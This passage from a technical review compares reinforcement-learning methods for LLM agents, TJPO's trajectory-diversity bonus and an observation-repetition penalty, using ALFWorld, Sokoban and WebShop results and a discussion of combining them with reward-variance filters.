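These results may not carry over to agents. A maths model writes one answer and stops, whereas an agent's early action determines what it observes next. Slightly rewording its first turn may not change the action it takes, but a small change in the action may lead to a completely different episode.

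### Rewarding rollouts for being different

*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* takes a more direct approach. In its method, Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO), the trainer decides in advance which differences between rollouts matter, and the algorithm gives extra credit for those differences.

1. The agent attempts a task eight times.
2. A program turns each rollout into a list of numbers, called a descriptor. In ALFWorld, the location descriptor records what share of the agent's trips went to each place. An alternative records what share of its actions belonged to each of 15 types, such as opening, taking or cleaning.
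3. The trainer calculates how far each rollout's descriptor is, on average, from the other seven.
4. It standardises these distances within the group, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
5. It multiplies the result by a weight λ and adds it to the rollout's usual advantage, which comes from GiGPO.

If *z*ᵢ is the descriptor of rollout *i* in a group of *G*, its credit *c*ᵢ and new advantage are

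$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert, \qquad \tilde{A}_i = A_i + \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

The credit for diversity has to differ between rollouts. If the trainer added the same bonus to all eight rewards, the group's average would rise by that amount and the bonus would cancel out.

An example from the study shows the size of the effect. A GiGPO agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. In seven of eight rollouts it visited the countertop, the dresser and the cabinet, and in the eighth it visited the toilet instead of the dresser. The eighth rollout's descriptor is 0.47 away from each of the others. The other seven descriptors are identical, so each has an average distance of 0.07 from the rest of the group. Standardising the average distances gives a credit of 2.65 for the eighth rollout and −0.38 for each of the others. With λ at 0.3,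 TJPO would add 0.79 to the advantage of the eighth rollout and subtract 0.11 from each of the others.

The GiGPO agent's group of rollouts had a diversity score of 0.118, measured as the average distance between rollouts. The TJPO agent scored 0.318 on the same task. Three of its rollouts went straight to the toilet, four checked the countertop first, and one still used the dresser. All 16 rollouts by the two agents succeeded, and the direct route was one action shorter than the GiGPO agent's usual route. In this case, TJPO produced different successful routes, not just more randomness.

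For the full comparison, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld once per setting and tested each agent on 128 prompts, with eight attempts per prompt. They measured diversity only among successful attempts. Without further training, they also tried two penalties that discourage the GiGPO agent from reusing tokens when it generates text.

| Agent | Success | Diversity of locations | Diversity of action types |
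|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 91.6% | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| GiGPO with presence penalty | 90.8% | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| GiGPO with repetition penalty | 92.3% | 0.087 | 0.049 |
| TJPO, location descriptor | 90.5% | 0.132 | 0.060 |
| TJPO, action-type descriptor | 86.8% | 0.100 | 0.078 |

TJPO increased the chosen kind of diversity by more than half and the other kind by a smaller amount. The two token penalties, which discourage repeated words, hardly changed either kind and did not lead the agent to different places.

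In the spray-bottle example, one different route among eight gave a score of 0.118, and two would give about 0.20. The TJPO agent's average of 0.132 therefore means that it still took much the same route in most of its attempts at a typical task. The gain over GiGPO is worthwhile, but the agent's strategies are still far from evenly spread.

The loss in success is uncertain. Besides average distance, the researchers tried a determinant-based score, which is close to zero when any two rollouts are nearly identical and grows as the whole group spreads out. With that score, the action-type version matched GiGPO's success and the location version fell to 87.8 per cent. With average distance, the action-type version lost more than the location version. Because the ranking reversed and each agent came from a single training run, losses of up to five points may partly reflect chance.

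Location diversity was 0.086 with λ at 0, 0.094 at 0.1, 0.132 at 0.3 and 0.136 at 0.5, so raising λ above 0.3 added little. Success stayed between 90 and 92 per cent. Successful episodes did not get longer overall, so the agent was not just adding detours to raise its diversity score.

TJPO also increased diversity in Sokoban, where the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model that sees the puzzle as an image. A score based on pairs of consecutive moves rose from 0.015 to 0.068, and a score based on the squares visited rose from 0.009 to 0.052. The two TJPO agents succeeded 84.3 and 80.6 per cent of the time. These scores are weaker evidence of different strategies, because swapping two harmless steps changes the pairs of moves. The second score, as defined, uses a replay of the agent's moves on an empty grid, so pushing against a wall would count as movement.

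The most useful experiment tested whether the extra variety helps when the usual route is unavailable. The researchers selected 15 ALFWorld tasks that an agent can solve in two places and made 30 test cases by ruling out each place in turn. In one version, they instructed the agent to avoid the place, and in the other, the environment blocked it without warning. Each agent attempted every case eight times.

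| Condition | GiGPO | TJPO (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Told to avoid a place | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Place blocked without warning | 77.9% | 85.4% |

TJPO gained about eight points in both altered conditions. This is slightly more than the margin of error would be if all 240 attempts were independent, but eight attempts at the same case are not independent, so the advantage could still be due to chance. The GiGPO agent still succeeded in more than three-quarters of the altered cases, so an agent that normally repeats one route may still be able to find another when it has to.

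TJPO can reward failure during training, because an unusual failed rollout earns the same bonus as an unusual successful one. The low reward for failing usually outweighs this bonus, but if all eight attempts fail, the rewards don't distinguish between them and the bonus can dominate. The bonus is still milder than the prediction reward in the Dark Room study, because TJPO applies λ after dividing by the standard deviation, so a smaller λ weakens it.

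TJPO's other weakness is that it can only reinforce differences that appear in the group. If all eight rollouts have the same descriptor, every credit is zero. A rarely used route is missing from most groups, so TJPO can rarely reinforce it. The method is therefore better suited to preserving alternatives from the start than to restoring them after the agent has settled on one route.

### Penalising an agent that goes in circles

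Dupty and colleagues address a different kind of narrowing, in which an agent gets stuck in a loop, repeating a failed action or walking between the same two places. Their method penalizes the agent whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one from the same episode. The penalty is one-fortieth of the reward for success. Observations that don't match earn nothing extra, so the agent has no incentive to wander once it knows what to do.

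The rule also discourages invalid actions. In ALFWorld, they all return the same message, "Nothing happens." The first invalid action in an episode is not penalized, because the message is new, but every later one is, even if the agent tries a different invalid action. Over an episode of 50 steps, an agent that saw nothing new would lose 1.25 times the reward for success.

Dupty and colleagues prove how the penalty relates to the variety of observations. If an episode has *L* observations, of which *D* repeat earlier ones, it has *L* − *D* distinct observations, and the entropy *H* of the observations lies between two limits:

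$$\log L - \frac{D+1}{L}\log(D+1) \;\le\; H \;\le\; \log(L-D)$$

Fewer repeats raise the entropy, *H*. With 51 observations, *H* is between 3.4 and 3.7 nats if there are ten repeats and between 0.9 and 2.4 nats if there are 40.

This entropy is measured within a single episode, so it does not capture how much the agent's solutions vary between attempts. The method can stop an agent from wasting an attempt, but it does not encourage the agent to succeed in different ways. An agent that took the same efficient route every time would see something new at every step and incur no penalty. The seven identical spray-bottle rollouts revisited no location and contained no invalid action, so this method would have done little to change them.

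In the best-controlled test, Dupty and colleagues trained two PPO agents that differed only in the penalty. They trained both from Qwen2.5-1.5B for 100 steps with the same random seed, then tested each on 128 ALFWorld episodes in familiar homes and 128 in new ones.

| Measure | Familiar, no penalty | Familiar, penalty | New, no penalty | New, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
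| Steps that repeat an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Distinct locations per episode | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Episodes in which the agent finds the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per episode | 9.9 | 4.7 | 10.1 | 5.1 |

Success rose by about 18 points in both settings, more than the margin of error of about 12 points. The timing also supports the explanation, because the drop in repetition came before the gain in success. Around step 50 of training, the agent with the penalty repeated observations on 51.5 per cent of steps, against 66.1 per cent for the agent without it, but the two agents' training success was still almost equal.

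The test was too short to show whether the penalty delays collapse, because both agents were still improving when it ended. Agents without the penalty might also catch up with more training. The benefit also depends on the size of the penalty. A penalty of one-tenth of the success reward destabilised training, and a penalty of one-hundredth gave no improvement over the baseline.

After 300 steps, the method reached 94.0 per cent on ALFWorld and 78.3 per cent on WebShop. GiGPO scored 86.7 and 65.0 per cent, but Dupty and colleagues took those figures from the original GiGPO paper. They also trained their own GiGPO agent on ALFWorld, which scored 89.1 per cent in familiar homes and 82.8 per cent in new ones, compared with 95.3 and 94.5 per cent for their method. Only the gap in new homes clearly exceeds the margin of error, and the penalty may not explain all of it because the two agents were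 trained with different algorithms.

The explanation is less convincing on WebShop, where the share of repetitive steps fell only from 43.3 to 40.8 per cent. That drop seems too small to account for a 13-point gain in success. Dupty and colleagues do not report a WebShop run with the penalty switched off, so some of the gain may come from other differences in training.

Their figures for ALFWorld are also inconsistent. In one comparison, the GiGPO agent averages 32.3 steps per episode and has a repetition rate of 45 per cent. In another, it averages 14.7 steps, and 17 per cent of its observations are repeated. The two comparisons define repetition differently, but that does not explain the difference in episode length. Their own method does better in both, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

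### Adding a filter to these methods

No reported run combines a reward-variance filter with either TJPO or the repetition penalty. The way these methods work suggests that adding the filter to either one without other changes would cause problems.

TJPO is safest when every attempt at a task succeeds, because any unusual rollout is then an alternative solution. But a group of successful rollouts has almost no reward variance, so the filter would discard it. All the spray-bottle rollouts succeeded, for example, so a filter would have dropped the task even though TJPO could have used it to diversify the agent's routes. This would happen often, since an agent that succeeds 91.6 per cent of the time on every task would have no failures in about half of its groups of eight.

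The filter would also discard groups in which every attempt fails, where TJPO's bonus is most likely to reward pointless wandering. A better combination would therefore discard those groups but keep the ones in which every attempt succeeds. The trainer could apply the reward-driven update to groups with mixed results, add the diversity credit only to successful rollouts, and train on the all-success groups with that credit alone.

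The repetition penalty creates the opposite problem, because it adds variance to groups that have no success. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, four with ten repeated observations and four with 40. Their rewards are −0.25 and −1, and the variance is 0.14. If a success is worth 1, a group of eight with one success and no repeats has a variance of only 0.11. A filter that used the variance of the total reward would rank the group of failures higher.

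Ranking tasks by the total reward may be useful early in training, when an agent must learn to stop looping before it can succeed. Later, it could fill the batch with tasks from which the agent learns only to fail more efficiently. Ranking by the success reward alone would avoid this, but it would also drop the failed groups from which the agent could learn to leave a loop. A trainer could start with the total reward and switch to the success reward once most groups contain at least one success.
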